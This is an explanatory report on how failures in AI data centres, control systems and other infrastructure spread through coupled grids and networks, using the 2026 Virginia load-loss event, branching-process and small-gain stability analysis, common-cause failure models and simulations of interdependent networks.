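# When locally contained AI failures spread through coupled infrastructure

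## What a contained failure is, and how infrastructures are coupled

A contained failure is one whose harm stays inside the system where it began. Designers of automated systems usually try to contain failures by having the system take a fail-safe action when a reading looks wrong, such as stopping, disconnecting or handing control to a person. Whether this contains the harm depends on what other systems are connected to it. Power grids, telephone networks, roads and water works rely on one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) now relies on them too, places heavy demand on some of them and in places helps to run them.

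At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia broke, and automatic equipment correctly took it out of service. Within two minutes, data centres across the area had disconnected from the grid and switched to their own generators, as their protective settings required. Demand on the grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts (MW). PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes this as the largest event of its kind in the history of PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States.

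Very little had gone wrong inside any one of those buildings. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, describes the usual course of events in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026): a switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, batteries take over, the generators get a start signal and the servers keep computing. Savalia calls this "a clean success", and it is for the building, but the power stations outside had to deal with the consequences. The question is under what conditions a failure that looks small from inside one AI system, or one building full of them, grows once other services are attached.

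PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the July event affected voltage, frequency and power flows across the entire Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that serves most of eastern North America, but the operators managed these effects safely. The event was therefore not a systemic failure, meaning one that stops a service well beyond the system in which it began.

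### The form of the claim

People who say that a system's worst case is small are claiming that no failure of system S causes a loss above L, provided the surroundings behave as assumed, though they rarely write this out. This is a bounded-worst-case claim. S might be a fleet of driverless taxis or a program that trades shares, and L might be a sum of money, a number of injuries or some hours of lost service.

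An engineer lists the ways a system S can fail, works out the harm from each with everything outside S held fixed, and takes the largest figure as the local bound. In symbols, if H(f, e) is the harm from failure f when the surroundings are in state e, the local bound is the largest value of H(f, e₀) over all the listed failures, where e₀ is the normal state of the surroundings. A more careful engineer lets e range over a set E of plausible conditions, including bad weather, and takes the largest value over both f and e.

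Both calculations treat e as independent of f. Coupling is any link through which the state of one system changes the state of another. Where S has such a link to its surroundings, the failure moves them to some new state e(f), and the relevant harm is H(f, e(f)). If e(f) lies outside E, the engineer's arithmetic may be correct, but it does not apply to the case. H must also include harm wherever it occurs. Counting only the data centre's own lost transactions would put the harm from the morning of 22 July at or near zero.

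A data centre that draws 60 MW (an invented figure) would account for 0.06 per cent of PJM's total demand shortly before the event, which was 99,984 MW. Its owner could truthfully say that the site can disconnect at any moment without disrupting the grid, but this assumes that neighbouring sites stay connected. On 22 July many of them disconnected as well, and total demand fell by nearly 4 per cent.

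A competent owner might leave the proviso unexamined partly because the owner cannot observe most of what it covers. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) note in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* that operators typically assess risk at the level of their own organisation, and may neither know nor care about threats that come from dependent infrastructures. A report for the UK National Infrastructure Commission similarly notes that people make decisions inside one system with limited information about the state of the others. An operator can usually estimate L for its own equipment, but has a harder time judging the state of equipment that others run.

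### What a grid does when something leaves it

Grids store very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which in North America is normally 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. When a large block of demand disappears, the turbines briefly keep delivering the same power, and the surplus speeds up the generators and raises the frequency. It reached 60.092 Hz on 22 July, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee. Engineers call it a load loss when users disconnect and demand suddenly falls.

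Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. Current loses some voltage on its way along a line, and a smaller current loses less. Meanwhile the capacitor banks, devices that operators switch in to hold voltage up under heavy demand, are still doing their job when nobody needs it any more. Engineers state voltage as a fraction of its normal value, "per unit", so that 1.0 is normal on any line. In a smaller Virginia event in July 2024, as NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) records, voltage dropped to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit while the short circuits lasted, and climbed as high as 1.07 per unit after the data centres had gone. On a 230-kilovolt line, 1.07 per unit is about 246 kilovolts. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids.)

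Relays protect the equipment by measuring current or voltage and signalling a circuit breaker to open if the reading leaves a set range. In 2024, the breakers cleared each short circuit in 42 to 66 milliseconds. Data centres also have their own protective devices, and their owners and suppliers choose the settings. Engineers use the term "ride-through" for a site's ability to stay connected and working through the voltage dip from a short circuit.

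Grid planners follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component. This is a bounded-worst-case claim about the grid, with a similar proviso that it covers only the failures planners have listed. It covers the loss of one 230-kilovolt line, but not the loss of that line together with a few thousand megawatts of customer load that disconnects in response, unless planners have included that load loss. After the 2024 event, NERC wrote that planners had historically prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous load losses of that size.

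### Four kinds of dependence

Two systems can be joined by more than wires. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) give the usual classification of these links in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, and call them interdependencies. Petit and Lewis (2015), in *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies*, keep that word for links that run in both directions and use "dependency" where one infrastructure influences or relies on another. The difference matters because a two-way link can return a disturbance to the system where it started.

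A *physical* dependence exists when one infrastructure needs the material output of another. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a railway and a coal-fired power station that each supply something the other needs. An AI data centre depends physically on the grid for electricity and often on a water utility for cooling.

A dependence is *cyber* when what passes between the infrastructures is information. A driverless taxi that needs the mobile network to reach a remote human helper has a cyber dependence, as does a grid control room that gets its demand forecast from an AI model in a distant data centre. If the same grid powers that data centre, the two depend on each other, and a power failure can cut off the forecast when the operators most need it.

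*Geographic* dependence exists when one local event can change the state of two infrastructures because they are close together. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable hung under the same bridge. The traffic on the bridge doesn't affect the messages in the cable, and neither affects the electricity, but damage to the bridge can cut off all three. Two AI companies that rent data halls on the same flood plain have this kind of dependence, however carefully they separate their networks.

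The remaining class, *logical* dependence, covers every mechanism that is not physical, cyber or geographic. In the paper's example, cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads and causes congestion, so human decisions make the link. An AI example would be if one company's driverless taxi injured a pedestrian and regulators in another city responded by suspending all of the company's cars there. A rule and a human judgement would link the two fleets, even though they share no streets. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts treat this class as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include it in their assessments. This omission is serious for AI because software is making more and more of these decisions.

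The classes overlap, as Rinaldi and colleagues acknowledge. In the July event, the voltage dip reached the data centres through wires, which is a physical link, but it affected so many sites because they were in the same part of Virginia.

Shared designs fit this scheme badly. Two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model may have no connection with each other, yet a flaw in the model can mislead both on the same day. The geographic class comes closest, but here the systems share a design rather than a physical structure such as a bridge. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest on conceptual grounds that failures may become correlated across institutions that depend on shared models or shared infrastructure. Savalia gives a more concrete example in Power Magazine: the data-centre industry copied reference designs from campus to campus, and "correlated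 design produced correlated tripping".

### Cascade, common cause and escalation

Stergiopoulos and colleagues, following Rinaldi, sort disruptions into three types. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure disables part of another. In a common-cause failure, one event or shared flaw disables several units, none of which causes the others to fail. In an escalating failure, one disruption worsens a separate, existing disruption or slows recovery from it, as when a telephone outage delays crews repairing storm damage.

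In this report, a "cascade" is any sequence in which each failure helps to cause the next, whether or not it crosses from one infrastructure to another. Power engineers use the word more narrowly, for a sequence of component failures within the electric system (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* describes the feature that matters in both senses, which is that each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely.

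Failures pass from one component to another by several routes. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes overload, where the remaining components take on the failed component's work and exceed their own limits, from direct dependence, where a component stops because something it needs has stopped. The Virginia data centres suggest another route, where a protective device detects an abnormal condition caused by other equipment going offline and disconnects equipment that is working properly.

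A 2004 accident in Rome, which did not involve AI, combined a common-cause failure with a cascade. Stergiopoulos and colleagues recount that a broken pipe flooded a major telecommunications site. The water knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. This common-cause failure violated the assumption behind any backup, that it will not fail together with the system it backs up. The failure then cascaded to other services. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, banks and post offices ran late, and the local electricity distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. The disruption reached many services but spread through few links, which seems to be typical. The same paper cites statistics compiled from media reports in which infrastructures four or five links down a chain are rarely affected.

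A cluster of failures is not enough to establish a cascade, because a common cause can produce the same pattern. To show that A's failure caused B's, an investigator needs a mechanism that leads from A to B, a timeline that fits that mechanism, and some reason to think that B would otherwise have survived.

The July event shows how hard this can be even with good records. The data centres disconnected from the grid in two waves. Wharton attributes the second to high voltage caused by the first, which would make the event a short cascade. But a preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local utility, published with Wharton's slides, puts the second wave ten seconds after the last automatic attempt to reconnect the broken line. In 2024, each such attempt had produced another dip in voltage. Some sites in the second wave may therefore have been reacting to the line rather than to the other data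 centres.

The answer affects the remedy. Engineers can interrupt a cascade by cutting or loosening the link that carries it. Changing the link does nothing against a common cause, so it is better to make the units less alike or keep them from encountering the same event in the same way.

### Three ways in which AI enters

AI can control an infrastructure or advise the people who do, as when a program recommends switching actions to grid operators. In the advisory case, a wrong recommendation is the initiating failure, and the harm spreads from the decision to follow it.

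AI services also depend on infrastructure. If the mobile network goes down, a driverless taxi may pull over, as its designers intended, but several hundred taxis doing so at once may block the streets. The AI has made no error in the ordinary sense. Its fail-safe action was safe for one car on an otherwise normal road, and the designers' local bound held only under those conditions.

AI facilities also put load on infrastructure. Voltage on a transmission line responds to how much power the servers draw, whatever they are computing. A draft NERC definition that Wharton quotes lists AI training and deployment alongside cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services, and the July figures do not separate AI work from the rest.

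Evidence about one of these arrangements does not automatically apply to the others. The July load loss is good evidence about coupling and about what happens when many fail-safe settings act at once, but it is not evidence that AI systems make bad decisions, since no AI decision was reported to have played a part. An experiment in which an AI controller chooses the wrong switch provides evidence about decisions, but little about how far the damage would spread on a real grid. The best records of that spread come largely from blackouts that involved no AI.

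## Theory of when a local bound survives coupling

Connecting a system to others can break its local bound even if nothing inside it changes. Failures may pass back and forth between systems faster than they die out. A loop between two stable systems may magnify a disturbance. Or one event may disable several units that their designers expected to fail separately. Each of these has its own test, which takes only a short calculation. Engineers worked out most of the math for control systems, power grids and nuclear plants, without AI in mind.

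### Failures that pass between systems

The simplest model of a cascade is the branching process, in which each failure causes a random number of further failures, and each of those does the same independently of the others. The average number of failures that each failure directly causes is the propagation ratio. If the ratio is 0.5, one initial failure causes an average of half a failure in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. The series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.5), so one initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including itself. At a ratio of 1, each generation is on average as large as the last, so the sum grows without limit.

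Four ratios describe how failures spread within and between two coupled systems. Let A be a power grid and B a set of automated control centres that draw power from A and help to run it. Suppose that each failure causes, on average, 0.5 further failures in its own system and c in the other. These ratios form a matrix R with rows (0.5, c) and (c, 0.5), where the column shows the system in which a failure happens and the row shows the system in which the failures it causes happen.

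Multiplying the current list of failures by R gives the expected next generation, and multiplying by R again gives the one after. The expected total is therefore the initial list multiplied by I + R + R² + …, where I is the identity matrix. This sum is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of R is below 1, in which case it equals (I − R)⁻¹, the matrix version of 1/(1 − 0.5). That eigenvalue is the factor by which the expected number of failures eventually grows or shrinks each generation, and in this example it is 0.5 + c.

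The averages in the table below depend only on the matrix. The last two columns also depend on the distribution of the number of children, which is assumed to be Poisson, the usual choice for counts of rare events. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) makes the same assumption for power grids.

| Cross ratio c | Largest eigenvalue | Average total failures from one | Standard deviation | Chance that the total reaches 100 |
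|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | negligible |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 20 | 87 | about 4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | no limit | no limit | about 8% |

Neither system changes internally from one row to the next. An inspector examining only A would find a ratio of 0.5 every time and could correctly report that a failure in A leads to two failures on average. When c is 0.3, the same initial failure leads to about 3.1 failures in A and 1.9 in B. The number in A rises because some failures spread to B and cause further failures in A.

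A bounded-worst-case claim is about the largest possible loss, but the matrix gives the average loss, which can be far smaller. When c is 0.45, more than half of all initial failures cause at most one more, but about one in 25 leads to a hundred or more. After a dozen incidents, an operator is more likely than not to have seen none of the large ones, and might sincerely describe the system as well contained.

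At c = 0.5 every cascade still ends, but the average size is infinite. Above that, some cascades would never end in an infinitely large system. At c = 0.7, for example, about 31 per cent of initial failures would start one. Real infrastructures are finite, so such a cascade stops when it runs out of components to disable or when somebody intervenes.

Whether failures can pass back from B to A makes a large difference. If they can't, an initial failure in A produces two failures there, these cause 2c failures in B, and each of those grows to two. The total is 2 + 4c, which is only 4 when c = 0.5. A one-way link increases the damage but can't by itself make it grow without limit. With links in both directions and both internal ratios at 0.5, growth is self-limiting as long as the product of the two cross ratios is less than 0.25. Ratios of 1.0 from A to B and 0.2 from B to A narrowly meet this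 condition, although one failure in A would then lead to 30 on average. The owner of A can't check this condition without knowing the ratio for failures coming back from B.

Qi and colleagues estimated such a matrix from 50,000 simulated blackout cascades on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. They recorded three kinds of failure: lines going out of service, customers losing supply, and nodes cut off from the main grid. Lines alone had a propagation ratio of 0.45, while the estimated largest eigenvalue for all three kinds together was 0.64. They concluded that an estimate based on only one kind of failure understates how close a grid is to the threshold.

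Qi and colleagues' own matrices suggest a different reading. In their simulations, a line outage led to 0.42 units of lost supply, but a unit of lost supply led to only 0.0018 line outages. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix for lines and lost supply is about 0.45, the same as for lines alone. Qi and colleagues also divided all the later failures by all the failures, which gave 0.55. They noticed the mismatch and preferred the higher figure because it needs no assumption about distributions. But that fraction rises whenever a line outage cuts off customers, even if losing those customers never causes another line outage. The link between lines and lost supply was almost entirely one-way, so it made blackouts larger without bringing them much closer to the threshold.

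The worked example also holds the internal ratio at 0.5 while c rises, but in practice a new link may lower that ratio, because a neighbouring grid can take up load that would otherwise have overwhelmed local lines. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found in a stylised "sandpile" model that a few links between two networks made large cascades rarer in each, while too many made them more common. The table is therefore not an argument for isolating everything.

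### Disturbances that go round a loop

A branching process counts separate failures, such as a line tripping or a server stopping. For quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage, frequency and prices, engineers use gain, the largest factor by which a system can magnify a disturbance. Lecture notes from KTH (2010), the technical university in Stockholm, define it as the largest ratio of output size to input size over all possible inputs. A system with finite gain is stable in the sense that a limited disturbance going in produces a limited one coming out.

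Suppose two such systems form a loop, with the output of each feeding into the other. According to the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if their gains, g₁ and g₂, multiply to less than 1. To see why, let a disturbance of size r enter the first system, and let e be the size of everything that reaches its input, including whatever returns from the loop. The returning part is at most g₁g₂e, so e ≤ r + g₁g₂e. Since g₁g₂ is below 1, rearranging gives e ≤ r/(1 − g₁g₂).

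With gains of 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.72, so the loop magnifies a disturbance by at most 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. Adding up the trips round the loop, 1 + 0.72 + 0.52 + …, gives the same answer, and Peet states the theorem in terms of this series in lecture notes on control theory. Replacing the second system with one whose gain is 1.3 raises the product to 1.04, and the theorem no longer guarantees a bound, even though the new system is also stable on its own.

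People easily confuse a finite gain with a gain below 1. Suppose a supplier proves that a controller never magnifies an error more than fivefold, so its gain is at most 5. If the buyer connects it in a loop with equipment whose gain is at most 0.3, the product of the two bounds is 1.5. Because this exceeds 1, the bounds don't guarantee that the loop is stable, even though both are true.

In infrastructure the two gains often have different units, so neither can be compared with 1 on its own. In an invented example, an area's data centres shed 200 MW of demand for every 1 per cent of excess voltage, and voltage rises by 0.4 per cent for every 100 MW shed. A 1 per cent excess then leads to 200 MW of load loss and a further rise of 0.8 per cent. The product of the gains is 0.8, and the loop can magnify a small disturbance fivefold. If developers double the number of data centres, using identical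 equipment and settings, the same excess sheds 400 MW and raises voltage by a further 1.6 per cent. Even though no owner had changed a setting, the disturbance would then grow on each pass around the loop until there were no more data centres to disconnect.

In that example the returning disturbance adds to the original one. In many loops it opposes the original, and then a product above 1 may do no harm. In an example from KTH's notes, the output of a smoothing system with a gain of 2 passes through a device with a gain of at most K and is then subtracted from the input. The theorem guarantees stability only for K below 0.5. But if the device multiplies its input by K, a little algebra shows that the loop is stable for every positive K. The theorem's condition ignores sign and timing, so it has to be strict enough for the worst combination of them.

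The small-gain condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) point out that for many feedback loops, neither this theorem nor another standard one can settle whether the loop is stable. An engineer who finds a gain product of 1.5 has a reason to study the loop further, but has not shown that it is unsafe.

Protective equipment adds a further difficulty because its gain depends on the size of the disturbance. A relay may not respond to an excess voltage of 3 per cent but disconnect an entire building at 10 per cent. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) handles such cases by replacing each fixed gain with a function of disturbance size. Roughly, the condition becomes that a disturbance of any size must shrink on each trip round the loop. A commissioning test that uses only small disturbances can't establish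 this, because the relay would appear to have no gain.

Most infrastructures have more than one loop. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the theorem to any number of coupled systems. They arranged the gains from each system to every other in a matrix. When the gains are fixed numbers, the theorem requires the matrix's largest eigenvalue to be below 1, the same condition as for R. When the gains vary with the size of the disturbance, it requires that no pattern of disturbances come back at least as large in every system at once, with a small margin to spare. As with R, an engineer needs figures from every system in the network to check this.

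### One cause behind several failures

Both tests concern systems that affect each other, so they would miss a common-cause failure such as the flood in Rome. Units that a flood disables together may have cross ratios of zero. Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem because their plants rely on duplicated pumps, valves and generators.

Their simplest tool is Fleming's beta-factor model. It divides each unit's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause that disables the whole group. Beta is the fraction with a shared cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default treatment of common-cause failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems across many industries.

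Suppose each of two backup generators fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now let beta be 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. Independent failures of both generators add only 0.0009 × 0.0009, which is less than one in a million. Both generators therefore fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

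A third identical generator would help very little. If failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of total failure to one in a billion. In the beta-factor model, the chance stays at about one in 10,000 because the shared cause disables all three. To lower that chance, the owner has to reduce beta, for instance by putting one generator on higher ground or buying it from another manufacturer.

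*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* puts typical values of beta at 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where the units share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Analysts often have to set the value by judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a method for digital control systems in nuclear plants in which analysts grade a system in eight categories, add up the points and divide by 51,000. Beta ranges from 0.001 for the best grade in every category to 0.3 for the worst. The double-failure probability for the same pair of units could therefore vary by a factor of about 300, depending on the grades.

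Better data would help, but they are scarce. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a great deal about how often a component fails but very little about how often it fails together with others. The American nuclear industry has one of the longest records, but its common-cause events are becoming rarer. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 such events from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves statisticians with less new data.

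Ma and colleagues also report that when motor-driven pumps failed to start, about 1.1 per cent of the failures disabled both pumps of a pair. The share was about 3.5 per cent when the cause was environmental, such as heat, smoke or debris. Because the average hides this difference, an analyst assessing whether two pumps will survive a fire should use the environmental figure.

No comparable record exists for AI models that back each other up. If two identical copies of a model receive the same input, beta is presumably close to 1, since the copies don't wear out separately and will tend to make the same mistake. The second copy then protects against a broken server but not against a wrong answer. Two models from different companies should do better, but how much better depends on how far their training data and methods overlap.

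The model also doesn't fit every arrangement. Ma and colleagues distinguish redundant copies of software that fail together from a single digital system whose failure disables many components at once, possibly across several systems. They recommend representing the single system as an explicit dependency in the plant model, without a shared-failure fraction. This would apply to an AI controller that operates all of a waterworks' pumps and valves, because it has no duplicates for a beta to describe and one wrong output can affect everything it controls.

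### How engineers make bounds combine

One way to prove that a large system is safe without analysing it all at once is to write an assume-guarantee contract for each component. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) describes such a contract as an assumption about how the component's environment will behave and a guarantee of what the component will do as long as that assumption holds. Separate teams can then verify separate components, and somebody checks that each component's guarantees are strong enough to support its neighbours' assumptions. The contract states the assumption about the environment that a local bound usually leaves unstated.

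Large numbers of small systems can make the check between components fail. For example, a grid operator may assume that the grid will never lose more than 1,000 MW of demand at once, while 50 data centres each guarantee never to drop more than 60 MW. Every guarantee can hold, but the operator's assumption fails if 17 sites drop 60 MW each at the same time, a total of 1,020 MW. No single data centre can guarantee the total, so someone else has to be responsible for it, and the sites must accept some limit on when they may disconnect.

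A contract also formally counts as satisfied when its assumption is false, because its guarantee applies only when the assumption holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework for systems with machine-learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract in this way. If the assumption holds in 90 per cent of simulated runs and the guarantee holds in 99 per cent of those, the contract is satisfied in 99.1 per cent of all runs, but the assumption and guarantee both hold in only 89.1 per cent. Anyone who quotes the first figure should also state how often the assumption held, particularly if the component can disturb its environment.

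For neural networks, the guarantee is hard to write. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) observes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for them. The paper instead uses a contract in place of the network when proving properties of the rest of the system. For example, a team might specify that a vehicle's vision system must report any obstacle within 50 metres, then prove that the brakes work given such reports. That proof is sound, but someone still has to show that the network meets its part of the contract.

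After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies combine complex interactions with "tight coupling", so that operators have neither the time nor the understanding to stop a local failure from spreading. He called the resulting accidents "normal" and thought that added safety devices often made matters worse by adding complexity. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) accepts that complexity and coupling raise risk, but objects that Perrow assigned them to whole industries when engineers choose them in each design. It also argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. In its example, every part of the Mars Polar Lander performed as specified, but the legs sent a spurious but expected signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted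 it as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

The branching model is hard to apply to the lander, because none of its parts broke, and to the Virginia data centres that switched to their own generators, because their equipment worked as configured. In cases like these, the analyst has to count harmful actions as well as breakdowns.

Leveson and colleagues give air traffic control as an example of coupling that designers deliberately kept loose. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited, regulated handovers between them, and the distance between aircraft is a buffer that leaves time to correct a mistake. Batteries, spare transmission capacity and stored water are also buffers, and in the terms used above they lower a cross ratio or a gain. Buffers also cost money or reduce the traffic a system can carry, so operators are often under pressure to use them up.

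Disconnection is the more drastic method. It reduces the cross ratio to zero because nothing passes along an open link. But disconnecting also disturbs the systems that remain. If a data centre adopts more sensitive settings, fewer grid faults will harm its servers, but more of them will cause it to disconnect its load from the grid. If the change halves the ratio in one direction and doubles it in the other, the product of the two and the distance from the threshold stay the same. The owner would still see an improvement because its own losses have fallen.

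Leveson and colleagues describe a similar problem with fail-safe actions in aviation. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may call off a landing, which is almost always safe because the ship usually operates in nearly empty airspace. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport is also doing the right thing, but some have nearly hit aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't see enough of the traffic to prevent this. Leveson and colleagues argue for changing the procedures, the runways or the distribution of traffic to make room for the manoeuvre. The same reasoning applies to driverless taxis that all pull over at once.

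### Ratios that change and are hard to measure

The inputs to this arithmetic are not constant. A heavily loaded line has less room to take on a failed neighbour's load, so the propagation ratio tends to rise with demand. Suppose both internal ratios in the earlier example increase from 0.5 to 0.6 on a hot afternoon. With c at 0.3, the average total goes from 5 to 10. With c at 0.45, the largest eigenvalue goes from 0.95 to 1.05, and the average total is no longer bounded, even though the links are the same ones that were acceptable that morning. The ratio can also rise during a single cascade because, as Dobson emphasises, each failure weakens what is left. A ratio averaged over many small incidents may therefore be too low for a large one.

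The ratios are also difficult to measure. Records show which components failed and when, but seldom which failure caused which. Qi and colleagues had to infer the causes statistically. They started with a guess at the matrix, used it to divide the failures among their possible causes, re-estimated the matrix from the result, and repeated this until the matrix stopped changing. They found that a good estimate needed about 1,400 simulated cascades for line outages alone and 6,500 for line outages combined with lost supply. Researchers can estimate ratios within a grid from utilities' outage records, but estimating a cross ratio between a grid and the AI services attached to it would require logs from both sides, and most such links have had few incidents.

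Errors in estimating c matter most near the threshold. If an analyst estimates c at 0.40, give or take 0.05, the average total lies between about 7 and 20. At 0.10, the same margin of error gives a range of only 2.2 to 2.9. A designer who can't measure a link accurately can still add enough buffering to keep the system well below the threshold, where accuracy matters less.

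## Simulations of coupled networks, with and without power flow

Researchers use simulations to study how failures spread between a country's power grid and its telephone network, because they can't cause a national blackout to find out. For more than fifteen years, they have disagreed about whether coupling makes systems more fragile. Physicists who studied abstract networks mostly concluded that it does, while power engineers who modelled the behaviour of electricity often concluded the opposite. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a link between two systems does.

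### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) started the dispute with a model that does not represent electricity. It has two networks, A and B, each a large set of randomly linked nodes. A might stand for power stations and B for the computers that control them. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and neither can work without the other.

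A node must also belong to its network's giant component, the one connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of the network. Nodes in smaller fragments count as failed, just as a computer cut off from the rest of a control network would be no use to it.

The cascade starts when the modeller removes a random share of A's nodes, and their partners in B fail immediately. A's remaining nodes split into one large cluster and some fragments, so the model removes the fragments and their partners in B. Because B's links differ from A's, these losses break B up in different places. The model then removes B's fragments and their partners in A, which breaks A up further. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

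Buldyrev and colleagues' equations give the share of nodes still working after each round. The table shows their results for two very large networks with an average of four links per node.

| Round | Network that breaks up | Working, if 35% of A fails at the start | Working, if 40% of A fails at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | A | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | B | 51% | 43% |
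| 3 | A | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | A | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | B | 46% | 27% |
| 13 | A | 46% | 18% |
| 14 | B | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | A | 46% | 0% |

Round 1 involves only A's own links, so A would also keep 59 and 53 per cent if it stood alone. The coupled pair settles at 46 per cent after the smaller loss and disappears after the larger one.

If k is the average number of links per node, the pair of coupled networks survives only if at least 2.4554/k of network A's nodes survive the initial failure. For k = 4 that is 61.4 per cent, so the pair collapses if the initial loss exceeds 38.6 per cent. A single network with the same k needs only 1/k, or 25 per cent, so it can lose up to 75 per cent.

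Coupling also makes failure more abrupt. As a single network nears its limit, its giant component shrinks smoothly towards nothing. The coupled pair still has 31 per cent of its nodes working at its limit, but a slightly larger initial loss leaves none. A survives the loss of 70 per cent of its nodes by itself, but not when it is coupled to B.

The collapse also looks mild for a long time. Between rounds 5 and 10, the pair that eventually collapses loses only about 1.5 percentage points per round. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) connects this plateau with a branching process whose propagation ratio is close to 1. Valdez and colleagues suggest that intervening during the plateau might stop the cascade with few resources. However, an operator might also take the slow losses as a sign that the cascade was nearly over.

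A single network with hubs, the few nodes with very many links, withstands random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. But in a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails. In their model, Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, a pair with a more unequal distribution of links collapses after a smaller initial loss.

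### Partial and distant dependence

Few infrastructures depend on each other node for node. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of servers with emergency power supplies, which keep running when the local power station stops. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) adds this partial dependence to the model by letting only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other.

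The collapse stayed abrupt when a large fraction of nodes depended on the other network, but became gradual, like that of a single network, when the fraction was small. If all of B depends on A and both have the same average number of links, the change comes when about 21 per cent of A's nodes depend on B. Giving roughly four-fifths of A's nodes independent supplies would therefore be enough to remove the sudden drop.

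A network that declines gradually can still fail completely. Parshani and colleagues stress that failures continue to pass back and forth even under weak coupling. With four links per node and 21 per cent dependence, their formulas imply that B's giant component vanishes once A has lost about 54 per cent of its nodes, leaving B with no working network. About a fifth of A is still working at that point.

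These results assume random links, whereas power lines and cables mostly join nearby places. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaced the random networks with two square lattices of 16 million nodes each. Even the slightest dependence between the lattices made the collapse abrupt. A single lattice holds together until it has lost about 41 per cent of its nodes, but the fully coupled pair fails at about 17 per cent.

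Gross and colleagues show that the robustness of two interdependent lattices depends heavily on how far the dependencies reach. If each node depends on the node at the same position in the other lattice, a failure in one lattice is repeated in the other but causes no further failures in the first, so the pair is as robust as a single lattice. If the nodes they depend on are a few steps away, the pair still declines gradually. Beyond a critical distance, a small hole of failed nodes can form by chance and spread outwards until both lattices have failed completely.

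A hole can also start from local damage. Under some conditions, a hole smaller than a critical radius does not spread, but a slightly larger one spreads and destroys both networks. The critical radius does not grow with system size, so enlarging the networks gives no protection.

A computer that monitors a substation from inside the building has a dependency of almost zero length. If the utility moves that job to a data centre 500 kilometres away, the dependency becomes much longer, even though the number of dependencies may stay the same. Under this model's assumptions, that would move the system closer to abrupt collapse. But the model assumes that a node fails immediately when its partner fails, and most of the engineers' objections concern that rule.

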